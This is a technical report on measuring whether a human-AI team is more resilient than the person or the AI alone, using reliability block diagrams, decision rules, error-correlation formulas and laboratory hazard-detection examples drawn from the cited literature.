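# When a human-AI system is more resilient than the person or the AI alone

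## What it means for a human-AI system to be more resilient than its parts

In a human-AI system, or hybrid, a person and an artificial intelligence both contribute to the same decision or task. For instance, a radiologist and an image classifier may read the same scan, or an air traffic controller may work with a program that predicts conflicts between flights. Researchers often describe such systems as more resilient than the people or the software in them. Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues (2025) write in *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control* that resilience emerges from the interaction between controller and AI, which makes a system "more than the sum of its parts". They also warn that a controller who trusts the AI too much grows less vigilant and may lose skill in the long run. Both claims are plausible, so combining a person with an AI could increase or reduce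 resilience. To find out which effect is larger, researchers need to specify what the system must withstand, for how long, and what it must outperform.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) considers a laboratory in which a researcher working alone spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%. Out of 100 hazards, the researcher misses 20. If the AI is no more likely to miss those 20 than any others, it misses 30% of them, which leaves 6 that neither notices. Together they catch 94, so an AI that misses more hazards than the researcher can still be worth using alongside them. Radpour uses these figures to dispute a conclusion drawn from LabSafety Bench, a test of AI models on laboratory safety. Its developers had judged current models unsafe to deploy because none passed 70% at identifying hazards.

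The arithmetic is right, but the 94% is a projection. It assumes that the researcher's misses are unrelated to the AI's, that somebody acts on every correct alarm, and that the researcher looks as carefully with the AI as without it. Radpour concedes that the gain depends on whether people heed the AI, and regards uncritically accepting its mistakes as the most dangerous case.

### Parts, failures and the links between them

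Most of the vocabulary comes from engineering. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) treat a system as a set of components, each itself a system, and intend their definitions to cover systems that include people. In the laboratory, the parts are the researcher and the AI. A part fails when its output differs from what the task requires, so missing a hazard is a failure. A failure mode is a specific way of failing and the conditions that cause it. For example, the researcher overlooks a frayed cable at the end of a night shift, or the AI overlooks a build-up of static charge because nothing in its input indicates one. Reliability is the probability of working correctly over a stated set of cases or period of time. The researcher's reliability is 80% over the hazards of an ordinary day and may be far lower at night.

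A human-AI system has redundancy when one part can do the job after the other has failed. Having two detectors does not guarantee redundancy. For example, if a laboratory stops work only when both the researcher and the AI raise an alarm, the AI cannot make up for anything the researcher misses.

Two parts fail independently if learning that one has missed a hazard doesn't change the probability that the other has missed it too. They are coupled if the state or output of one affects how likely the other is to fail. Avižienis and colleagues use a nearly equivalent term, dependence, for the extent to which one system's dependability affects another's. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that as an AI becomes more reliable, it may become harder and more expensive for organisations to motivate people to oversee it well, as the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight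 Harder* describes. An improvement in one part can thus make the other worse. Coupling can also help. Radpour suggests that even a clumsy warning may make a distracted researcher stop and look again.

The parts' failures can be correlated even when the parts don't influence each other. For example, a researcher and an AI that never communicate may both miss the static charge because it is hard to detect.

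### Three meanings of resilience

Engineers often call a system resilient when it seldom fails. In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie notes that computing specialists have used "resilient" essentially as a synonym for "fault-tolerant" for more than thirty years. He proposes a narrower definition of resilience as the persistence of dependability when a system faces changes in its technology, its environment or what people ask of it. Under this definition, a 94% catch rate at the laboratory on ordinary days shows only reliability. It becomes evidence of resilience when the cases include disturbances, meaning events or conditions that can make a part or the whole hybrid fail, such as fatigue, an outage or an unfamiliar chemical.

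Resilience can also mean fast recovery. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) measures how well people keep performing when AI advice deteriorates, and the same calculation can be applied to a hybrid. The calculation divides performance at each moment by performance before the disturbance, then records the deepest drop and the average shortfall over a fixed window. Suppose the AI in the laboratory goes down for two days out of ten and the researcher carries on alone at 80%. Relative to the hybrid's usual 94%, the deepest drop is about 15%, and the average shortfall over the ten days is about 3%. An eight-day outage would have the same depth and four times the shortfall. If the baseline is instead the researcher's own unaided 80%, neither outage causes any loss. Liu therefore argues that a resilience score is meaningless without a stated function, baseline,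 challenge and observation window.

The third meaning comes from ecology. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished stability from resilience, which earlier analyses had tended to merge. Stability is the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system that returns faster and fluctuates less is more stable. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and persist. In the forests of eastern Canada, outbreaks of an insect called the spruce budworm had destroyed much of the mature fir six times since the early 1700s. The outbreaks also kept the fir from crowding out spruce and birch, and the whole community survived. Holling concluded that the community was highly unstable and that this instability made it enormously resilient.

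Resilience in this sense has a limit. A small crater lake in Italy stayed unproductive for many centuries while the land around it turned from steppe to grassland to forest. Then, about 171 BC, the Romans built a road, the Via Cassia, which subtly changed the flow of water, and the lake became rich in nutrients. Holling describes such systems as having domains of attraction, ranges of conditions within which they keep to one pattern of behaviour. A shock that pushes a system out of its domain causes it to settle into another pattern, possibly permanently.

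In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) later defined engineering resilience as resistance to disturbance and speed of return, and ecological resilience as the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different state. He argued that managers can secure the first while eroding the second. For example, bursts of heavy grazing by wild herds on African grasslands had maintained a mixture of productive grasses and deep-rooted, drought-resistant ones. When ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate grazing by cattle, the productive grasses spread and output rose for a time, but the land could no longer withstand a drought without turning to shrub.

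A laboratory could reach a similar tipping point. Suppose its human-AI hybrid consistently catches 94% of hazards and recovers from every brief outage within the hour, but the researchers gradually stop inspecting anything themselves. A long outage might then leave nobody competent to check, and switching the AI back on would not by itself restore the old catch rate. The comparison with lakes and grasslands is an analogy, not evidence that hybrids have tipping points. Only studies of people who have used AI for a long time could provide that evidence.

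*Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) divides resilience into four concepts. Two of them, rebound and robustness, correspond closely to fast recovery and few failures. The third, graceful extensibility, is the opposite of brittleness when a surprise challenges a system's boundaries, which is close to Holling's concern. The fourth, sustained adaptability, is the capacity to keep adjusting to future surprises, and no test of a single shock can measure it. This report counts failures when it calculates joint failure (both parts failing on the same case), shared errors and disagreement. It measures speed of recovery when one part drops out and the other must take over, and it uses Holling's meaning when long reliance wears skill away.

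### The claim in exact form

Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, argue that anyone measuring resilience must specify the resilience of what, to what, and over what time. Their example is the iron axe, which made early farming societies more resilient in one period but less resilient in the next. It let them clear more forest and grow more food, but they eventually cleared so much that leaving fields fallow no longer kept the soil fertile.

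Research on human-AI interaction already has a formal comparison between a team and its members, though it leaves most of this out. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity on a set of cases with known answers. If L is the error that each makes over those cases, the hybrid achieves complementarity when

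L(hybrid) < min{L(person), L(AI)}.

If a human-AI system only has to outperform the person and the AI alone, an incompetent person and a bad AI can qualify by being slightly less bad together. Current formulations also don't specify how well that advantage must hold up when the data, the AI or the person changes.

A claim about resilience therefore needs three more terms: a named set of disturbances D, a period T, and a threshold q below which performance counts as failure. Let R be the share of the period T that a system spends at or above q while the disturbances in D occur. The hybrid is more resilient than its parts when

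R(hybrid) > max{R(person), R(AI)},

with the same D, T and q throughout. The formula accommodates all three meanings. A system that seldom fails spends little time below the threshold, one that recovers quickly soon climbs back above it, and one that tips into a worse state stays below it for the rest of the period.

Radpour's figures show how much the threshold matters. On a night shift, the tired researcher catches only 50% of hazards while the AI still catches 70%, so by the same calculation as before, the hybrid catches 85%. In this example, the period is a year, a third of the shifts fall at night, and, for simplicity, each rate holds exactly in every shift.

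| Threshold: share of hazards caught | Researcher alone | AI alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | two thirds of shifts | all shifts | all shifts |
| 75% | two thirds of shifts | no shifts | all shifts |
| 90% | no shifts | no shifts | two thirds of shifts |

At a threshold of 75%, the hybrid is much more resilient than either the researcher or the AI alone. At 60% it is not, because the AI alone never falls short either, so the measure shows no benefit from adding the researcher. At 90% the hybrid is again more resilient than both, but it still falls short every night, so a system can be more resilient than its parts without being safe enough.

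### Better than whom?

Radpour reports a "net safety gain" of 35 percentage points for the night shift, from 50% caught by the researcher alone to 85% caught by the hybrid. The AI alone would have caught 70%, so the gain over the better part is 15 points. Beating the person alone is much easier, and a hybrid can do it even when the person contributes nothing. If the tired researcher simply accepts whatever the AI reports, the hybrid catches 70%, which is 20 points better than the researcher alone and no better than the AI alone. If the researcher adds nothing and also dismisses one in ten of the AI's correct alarms, the hybrid catches 63%, which is still 13 points better than the researcher alone but 7 points worse than the AI alone.

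*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats improvement on the unaided person as a minimum, and notes that many studies reached it mainly because the AI was more accurate than the person to begin with. Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. Without the AI's own error rate, that result supports only the claim that the combination outperformed the unaided person, not that it also outperformed the AI alone.

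*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" for cases where people with AI do better than people alone, and "synergy" for cases where they do better than either people or AI alone. It summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but significantly worse than the better of the two alone. That average may understate what is possible. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same literature and found that most experiments had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. Experiments with such feedback showed somewhat higher synergy, though this finding is tentative.

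Some systems do pass the stronger test. In an inventory-management experiment, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested people and a language model, each paired with a conventional optimisation algorithm that gave recommendations, and a team that combined all three. The team scored 0.534, about 10% more than the better pair's 0.484. The gain was smaller in *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which combined human and AI judgements on 1,886 items and reached 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have added no more than 8.9 points to the AI's accuracy.

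None of these averages shows whether a hybrid is more resilient than its parts. A hybrid that only matches its better part under normal conditions may still keep working longer than either part during an outage, and one that outperforms both on a fixed set of cases may fail when conditions change.

"The person alone" can mean a researcher who regularly inspects the laboratory unaided, or one who has relied on the AI for years and suddenly has to work without it. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) recommends tracking unaided competence after months of AI use, because people's ability to respond to failure can decline even while short-term performance is at its strongest. Suppose the practised researcher catches 80% of hazards, the reliant one 60%, and the AI 70%, while the hybrid catches 76% because the researcher ignores some alarms and pays less attention. The hybrid outperforms the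 AI and the reliant researcher, but does worse than the practised researcher did before the AI arrived. A laboratory deciding whether to adopt the AI should compare the hybrid with the practised researcher, provided that its staff would stay in practice without the AI. A laboratory that has used the AI for years and wants to know how an outage would affect hazard detection should measure its current staff. Using that second baseline to justify adoption would treat the skill people lost by relying on the AI as evidence in favour of adopting it.

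Whichever baseline applies, the argument has to establish five things. The arrangement must give redundancy, so that a hazard caught by either part can stop the work. Joint failures must be rare enough, which cannot be inferred from the separate reliability of each part. The laboratory needs a combination rule, a procedure for turning two answers into one, that keeps the correct answer more often than it discards it. Coupling between the parts must stay limited, or at least its harm must be smaller than the benefit of adding the second part. The advantage must last for the whole period the claim covers, as the AI receives updates, staff turn over and hazards change.

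## How the person and the AI are connected, and which errors count

Whether the person or the AI can make up for the other's failure depends on how the two are connected. Engineers draw these connections as reliability block diagrams, in which each block represents a part of the system. The system works as long as a path of working blocks runs from the left side of the diagram to the right.

```
Series       ----[ researcher ]----[ AI ]----

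                 +--[ researcher ]--+
Parallel     ----|                  |----
                 +------[ AI ]------+
```

A series system fails if either block fails, while a parallel system fails only if both do. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the formulas for parts that fail independently. The reliability of a series system is the product of its parts' reliabilities: 80% × 70% = 56%. The failure probability of a parallel system is the product of its parts' failure probabilities, as in Radpour's example.

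Many real systems combine parallel and series connections. Radpour's 94% covers only noticing a hazard, and somebody must then shut off the gas. Suppose only the researcher can do this, and succeeds 95% of the time. The two detectors are in parallel with each other and in series with the shutdown. NIST's method is to replace the two detectors with a single 94% block and multiply by 95%, which gives about 89%. Even a perfect AI could not raise the result above 95%, because the researcher would still have to shut off the gas.

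### Five common arrangements

Under an "either" rule, the work stops if the researcher or the AI raises an alarm. Under a "both" rule, it stops only if both do. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives their medical names, "believe the positive" and "believe the negative".

A "both" rule saves labour because the researcher needs to check only the cases that the AI flags. If the AI stays silent, the researcher's opinion cannot change the outcome. An organisation might describe this as having a human confirm every alert. This extra check protects against false alarms, but not against hazards that the AI misses, because the researcher never sees them.

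In many hybrids the AI only advises, and the person decides after seeing its answer. The block diagram then depends on how the person uses the advice. A researcher who acts on every alarm, their own or the AI's, is applying an "either" rule. A researcher who acts only when they have spotted a hazard unaided and the AI has flagged it too is applying a "both" rule. If the researcher always copies the AI, the hybrid makes the same errors as the AI alone.

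*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calls this arrangement a tandem, because information passes from one decision-maker to the next. Ideally, the person needs less evidence to raise an alarm when the aid indicates a hazard. The paper cites earlier work showing that a tandem of ideal decision-makers, who all make the best use of their information, does at least as well as combining their separate judgements afterwards. Error rates measured by testing the person and the AI separately may not hold in a tandem, since the person's errors can change once they see the AI's answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes the assumption that neither sees the other's output as idealised.

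An AI can also judge easy cases itself and pass hard ones to the person. This resembles a medical rule that Fanshawe and colleagues call "believe the extreme", under which only patients with an unclear first result take a second test. Suppose the AI passes 20 of 100 hazards to the researcher and misses 20 of the other 80. If the researcher misses 20% of the hard ones, or 4, they miss 24 in total, compared with 6 under the "either" rule. The researcher has less to do, but nobody checks the cases on which the AI is confidently wrong.

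Finally, either the person or the AI can do the job with the other as a backup. This helps only if something detects the failure and the backup takes over in time.

The words "series" and "parallel" cause some confusion because they have different meanings in medicine and in block diagrams. In medicine, they describe the order of testing. "Parallel testing" means giving every patient every test, and "serial testing" means that the first result determines whether a patient takes the next test. In a block diagram, they describe which combinations of failures stop the system from working.

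### Misses and false alarms

To compare the rules, a laboratory also needs false-alarm rates, which Radpour does not give. Suppose the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI 30%, as before, and each raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. Suppose also that their misses are independent among real hazards and their false alarms are independent among safe cases. Their alarms will still tend to coincide across all cases, because both respond to real hazards.

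| Rule | Misses, as a share of hazards | False alarms, as a share of safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Either | 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% | 1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 19% |
| Both | 1 − (0.80 × 0.70) = 44% | 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% |

The block diagram depends on the type of error. Under the "either" rule, the researcher and the AI are in parallel for misses, since both must miss a hazard for it to get through. They are in series for false alarms, since a false alarm from either one stops safe work. Under the "both" rule, they are in series for misses and in parallel for false alarms.

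Neither an "either" rule nor a "both" rule can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time. Fanshawe and colleagues give inequalities that hold however strongly the errors are correlated. An "either" rule, which flags a case when the person or the AI flags it, misses no more cases than whichever of them misses fewer, but raises at least as many false alarms as whichever raises more. A "both" rule, which flags a case only when they both do, raises no more false alarms than whichever raises fewer, but misses at least as many cases as whichever misses more.

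Suppose the laboratory handles 10,000 cases, 100 hazardous and 9,900 safe. The last three columns give the total harm from all errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each missed hazard as 10, 50 or 100.

| Who decides | Misses | False alarms | Cost at 10 | Cost at 50 | Cost at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher alone | 20 | 990 | 1,190 | 1,990 | 2,990 |
| AI alone | 30 | 990 | 1,290 | 2,490 | 3,990 |
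| Either | 6 | 1,881 | 1,941 | 2,181 | 2,481 |
| Both | 44 | 99 | 539 | 2,299 | 4,499 |

The "both" rule works best when a miss counts as much as 10 false alarms, and the "either" rule works best when a miss counts as much as 100. At 50, the researcher alone does better than the hybrid, whichever rule it uses.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, explain why the better arrangement depends on how serious each kind of error is. They compared firms in which either of two managers can accept a project with firms in which both must approve it. The firms act differently only when the managers disagree, so the better rule depends on whether the projects they disagree about are worth accepting on average. In the laboratory, the researcher and the AI disagree about 38 hazards and 1,782 safe cases. Stopping work for all of these is worthwhile only if a missed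 hazard is worse than about 47 false alarms.

The managers in that model are equally accurate, so it doesn't matter which of them says yes, but the researcher and the AI differ in accuracy. The researcher is the only one to raise an alarm in 24 hazards and 891 safe cases, or about 37 false alarms for each extra hazard caught. The AI is the only one in 14 hazards and 891 safe cases, or about 64 false alarms for each. If a miss is as bad as 37 to 64 false alarms, the laboratory should act on the researcher's lone alarms and ignore the AI's, which means leaving the decision to the researcher. In that range, adding the AI brings no benefit unless the laboratory has more information than two yes-or-no answers, such as how confident the researcher and the AI each are in the case.

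How often hazards occur matters as much as the cost. If 1,000 of the 10,000 cases were hazards, the two break-even points would fall to about 3 and 6.

Radpour calls a false alarm "an operational friction" and a missed hazard "a systemic catastrophe". The "either" rule would be justified if a missed hazard is sufficiently worse than a false alarm. But under that rule, the laboratory gets 94 correct alarms and 1,881 false ones, so only about one alarm in 21 is real. If each false alarm took ten minutes to check, staff would spend more than 300 hours on them. They might start to ignore the alarms, and the catch rate would then fall below 94%.

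A third detector allows a compromise. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) considers groups of neural networks that detect pedestrians for automated driving. If one network is enough to report a pedestrian, false detections should rise as the group grows, so the paper also considers requiring a minimum number of networks to agree. Suppose the laboratory adds a second AI with the same error rates as its first, and stops work when any two of the three detectors report a hazard. If all errors are independent, the laboratory misses about 17% of hazards and raises false alarms in about 3% of safe cases, both lower than the researcher's own rates. Two similar AIs would probably share many errors, though, which would make the improvement smaller.

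A computer security simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) combines both rules. Any of three AI-assisted detectors could flag an attack, and together they caught 98.4% of attacks and raised false alarms on 14.3% of harmless events. A human analyst then reviewed some of the alerts, confirming 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms among them, while the system acted automatically on the unreviewed alerts. When the analyst reviewed 12% of alerts, the system acted on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. When the analyst reviewed every alert, these figures fell to 88.5% and 0.7%.

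Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing everything is not optimal and that organisations should aim for some intermediate share, but their model supports a weaker conclusion. Attacks make up 2% of events in the model. Among 10,000 events, an analyst who reviews all of them instead of 12% lets about 17 more attacks through but avoids about 1,170 false alarms. Full review is worse than 12% review only if a missed attack does more harm than about 70 false alarms. As the analyst reviews more, missed attacks rise and false alarms fall, both in a straight line. If each type of error does a fixed amount of harm, the least harmful policy is therefore to review either everything or nothing. The error rates are illustrative, so the simulation shows how the trade-off works but doesn't estimate its size in any real security team.

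### When correlated errors help

The calculations so far assume independent errors. Suppose instead that the AI misses all 20 hazards that the researcher misses, plus 10 others. Under the "either" rule, the hybrid now misses 20 hazards instead of 6, so the AI adds nothing to detection. Under the "both" rule, the hybrid misses 30 instead of 44, because the two sets of misses overlap more and therefore include fewer hazards in total.

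The same thing happens whenever the separate failure rates stay fixed, because

P(at least one fails) = P(person fails) + P(AI fails) − P(both fail).

If the person and the AI each fail as often as before but fail together more often, the chance that at least one of them fails drops by as much as the chance that both fail rises. Correlation therefore hurts a system that fails only when both fail, and helps a system that fails when either does.

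*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) examines security software that uses a language model in two steps. The first step sorts network traffic into broad categories, and the second identifies the specific type of attack. A step fails when its set of proposed answers omits the correct one, and the whole process fails if either step fails. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between the two steps' failures was 0.298. Li then calculated the effect of this correlation if each step failed 5% of the time.

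| | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.298 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one step fails | 9.75% | 8.33% |
| Both steps fail | 0.25% | 1.67% |

In 10,000 cases, the two steps produce 1,000 failures in total, whether or not the failures are correlated. Correlation makes more of them fall on the same cases, so they affect 833 cases instead of 975. This helps the security software, which needs both steps to succeed. If the steps were backups for each other, the same correlation would make the system fail almost seven times as often. Li calculated this second effect but did not test a redundant system.

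When two tests tend to make the same errors, combining them catches fewer extra cases than if their errors were independent, but it also adds fewer false alarms. In a study by Fanshawe and colleagues, 1,309 patients took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected 9 of the 10 cancers and gave false alarms in 9.9% of the patients without cancer. If the errors were independent, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive should have caught 99% of cancers, with false alarms in 18.9% of the other patients. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so detection stayed at 9 out of 10. False alarms rose only to 13.6%, because many of the patients without cancer who tested positive the first time did so again. Ten cancers are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the false-alarm rate is based on 1,299 patients. A repeated test is also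 more likely to repeat its own errors than an AI is to repeat a person's.

Correlation among misses is separate from correlation among false alarms, and for each rule, one improves the results and the other worsens them. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes the two harmful combinations, shown in the top left and bottom right cells below.

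| Rule | Misses coincide more often | False alarms coincide more often |
|---|---|---|
| Either | More misses | Fewer false alarms |
| Both | Fewer misses | More false alarms |

A laboratory should therefore measure error correlation separately for hazards and safe cases. Because safe cases vastly outnumber hazards, the correlation across all cases could be low even if misses are highly correlated.

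With three or more parts, correlations between pairs are not enough to predict the effect. In Li's example, each of three steps fails half the time and every pair of steps has a correlation of 0.08. The chance of at least one failure can be 73% or 96%, depending on how often all three fail together, compared with 87.5% if the steps were independent. A laboratory that adds a second AI or a second researcher would have to record how often all three fail on the same case.

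### What to settle before calculating

The hybrid's catch rate depends on who can act on an alarm. If the AI can stop the work itself, the "either" calculation may apply. If it can only send the researcher a message, the outcome depends on how the researcher responds. For example, if the researcher heeds only half of the AI's correct warnings about hazards they had missed, the catch rate falls from 94% to 87%.

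A laboratory might let the AI stop the work but allow the researcher to cancel the stop. This would remove some false alarms, but every correct alarm that the researcher cancels would become a miss. If the researcher can overrule the AI but the AI can't overrule the researcher, the laboratory needs to calculate the effect on the AI's alarms and the researcher's alarms separately.

With the error rates above, the researcher and the AI would disagree in 1,820 of 10,000 cases, and the laboratory has to decide what happens then. Stopping work until somebody has checked applies an "either" rule in the meantime, while continuing applies a "both" rule. The laboratory also has to decide how to treat a missing answer. During an AI outage, a researcher working under the "either" rule still catches 80% of hazards. Under a strict "both" rule, the researcher's alarm can't stop the work by itself, so the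 hybrid catches none unless the laboratory lets the researcher act alone.

The person and the AI can fully back each other up only if each can finish the job alone. An AI that can detect a gas leak but can't close the valve is a backup for noticing the leak, but not for stopping it. If the researcher has left the building, the AI's alarm won't stop the leak, even though it is correct.

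## Calculating how often both fail together

Radpour multiplies miss rates of 20% and 30% to get a joint failure rate of 6%, which assumes that the researcher's misses are unrelated to the AI's. The argument for this assumption draws on the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Researchers miss hazards because they are tired, because they concentrate on one task and overlook what is around it, or because months of routine have made a risky practice seem normal. A language model doesn't get tired or grow used to danger. Radpour therefore expects an AI that advises or audits to make errors largely unrelated to lapses in human attention, unless the researcher simply accepts its answers.

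The paper does not measure how often a person and an AI miss the same hazard. It discusses why each fails, but joint failure depends on which hazards each one misses. For example, a researcher can overlook a static charge because they are tired, and an AI, which doesn't tire, can overlook the same charge for another reason.

### What the two miss rates leave open

To measure the overlap, score each hazard 1 if the researcher misses it and 0 if the researcher catches it, then do the same for the AI. The error correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the two lists of scores. If pH is the person's miss rate and pA is the AI's, then

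P(both miss) = pH × pA + ρ × √(pH(1 − pH) × pA(1 − pA)).

The first term is Radpour's 6%. The second is the covariance of the two lists, which is positive if the misses tend to coincide and negative if they tend to fall on different hazards. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) derive the same sum for two computer programs in *Modelling software design diversity*. In the laboratory, the square root is about 0.183, so each 0.1 increase in correlation adds about 1.8 percentage points to the joint failure rate.

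| Error correlation | Both miss | Hybrid catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 7.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.3 | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| 0.76 | 20% | 80% |

All six rows are consistent with a researcher who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 30%. In the first row, the AI's 30 misses out of 100 all fall among the 80 hazards that the researcher catches. In the last row, the AI misses all 20 hazards that the researcher misses and 10 others, which keep the correlation below 1. In general, the joint failure rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. It can be zero unless the two miss rates add up to more than 100%, in which case it must be at least the amount above 100%.

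Rearranging the formula gives the highest correlation at which a claim still holds. If acceptable performance means catching at least 90% of hazards, the daytime hybrid qualifies only if the correlation is at most about 0.22. On the night shift, when the researcher misses 50% of hazards, a 75% threshold allows a correlation of up to about 0.44. A laboratory can calculate these limits before measuring the correlation, then use them to work out how precise the measurement needs to be.

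Correlation can also matter more than accuracy. Radpour's examples include a weaker AI that catches only 60% of hazards. If its errors are uncorrelated with the researcher's, the two together miss 8% of hazards. The AI that catches 70% is a worse partner if the correlation between its errors and the researcher's is above about 0.11.

The rarer the individual failures, the more a given correlation multiplies the rate of joint failure. In the laboratory, a correlation of 0.1 raises joint failure by less than a third. For two programs that each fail on one case in 1,000, the same correlation raises it about a hundredfold, from one case in a million to one in 10,000. Testing can rarely rule out such an increase. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, and 46,000 for a rate below one in 10,000. At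 the same ratio, one in a million would require 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

### Hard cases make separate failures coincide

In the 1980s, software engineers worked out how the errors of parts that never communicate can be correlated because some cases are harder than others. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method's supporters hoped that the versions would fail independently.

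Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a task. The difficulty of a case is the share of these programs that fail on it. If 60% of them fail on a particular case, two programs drawn separately both fail on it with probability 0.6 × 0.6. Averaging over all cases gives

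P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

If the failures were independent, the probability of joint failure would be the square of the average difficulty. The actual probability is that square plus the variance in difficulty, so it is never lower, and it is equal only if every case is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give. The coins don't influence each other, but seeing one land tails makes the second condition more likely, which makes the other coin more likely to land tails too.

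The effect can be much larger when most cases are easy and a few are hard. Littlewood and colleagues construct an example in which 99% of cases never make any program fail, while the other 1% vary in difficulty. On average, a program fails on 0.58% of cases. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of cases. In the example, both fail on 0.37%, more than 100 times as many.

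A researcher and an AI are not two draws from the same population, and what is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods, so that each method has its own pattern of difficulty. For a person and an AI, their result becomes

The probability that the person and the AI both miss equals the person's average miss rate times the AI's average miss rate, plus the covariance of the two miss rates across cases.

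Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. For example, out of 100 hazards, 80 might be fairly easy for the researcher to spot and 20 hard, while two AIs each miss 30% overall.

| | 80 easier hazards | 20 harder hazards | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher misses | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| First AI misses | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| Second AI misses | 35% | 10% | 30% |
| Researcher and first AI both miss | 2% | 42% | 10% |
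| Researcher and second AI both miss | 3.5% | 6% | 4% |

The first AI tends to miss the same hazards as the researcher. Together they miss 10%, with an error correlation of 0.22, and more than four fifths of these joint failures are on the 20 harder hazards. The second AI is better at those harder hazards, so it and the researcher together miss only 4%, with a correlation of −0.11. An evaluation that reported only average accuracy would rate the two AIs as equal.

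Multiplying the averages gives 6% for both AIs, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. Assuming independence can therefore underestimate or overestimate how often both fail together. Without evidence about how much the failures overlap, the only estimate that cannot be too low is the upper limit of 20%, at which the AI contributes nothing.

An AI that misses more hazards overall can still be the better partner. If the second AI missed half of the easier hazards instead of 35%, it would miss 42% overall. But the researcher and this AI would both miss only 5.2% of hazards, about half the share that the researcher and the first AI would both miss. This AI might also raise more false alarms, which these figures leave out.

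Littlewood and colleagues doubted that designers could count on negative covariance. When Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for two sets of real programs, it was positive in one and negative in the other. The negative result came from a rather contrived experiment in which researchers had planted errors. Using different development methods still helps when the covariance is positive, as long as it is smaller than for two programs developed the same way. But this comparison assumes that the methods are equally reliable on average. A very different partner can be so unreliable that the benefit of the difference is lost.

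### Independence on each case and independence overall

Even when the researcher and the AI work separately, their failures can still be correlated. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the same reasoning to breast cancer screening, where a program marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. If the reader and the program search the image separately, their misses are independent on any given image, meaning that the program's success or failure doesn't change the reader's chance of missing the cancer. Over all images, however, their misses are independent only if the covariance between their chances of missing the cancer is zero.

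The table above assumes independence on each case, so multiplying is valid in each of the first two columns. Multiplying fails in the last column, which mixes easier and harder hazards. Among the 30 hazards that the first AI misses, the researcher also misses 10, or 33%. Among the 70 that it catches, the researcher misses 10, or 14%. Someone who saw only these two percentages might conclude that the AI's failures were causing the researcher's, although neither saw the other's answers. Strigini and colleagues warn of this problem with real data. A group of cases that looks uniform may contain easy and hard ones, so the person reading the images can seem to depend on the program when both are responding to the images. If that person sees the program's output first, independence can also fail on individual cases.

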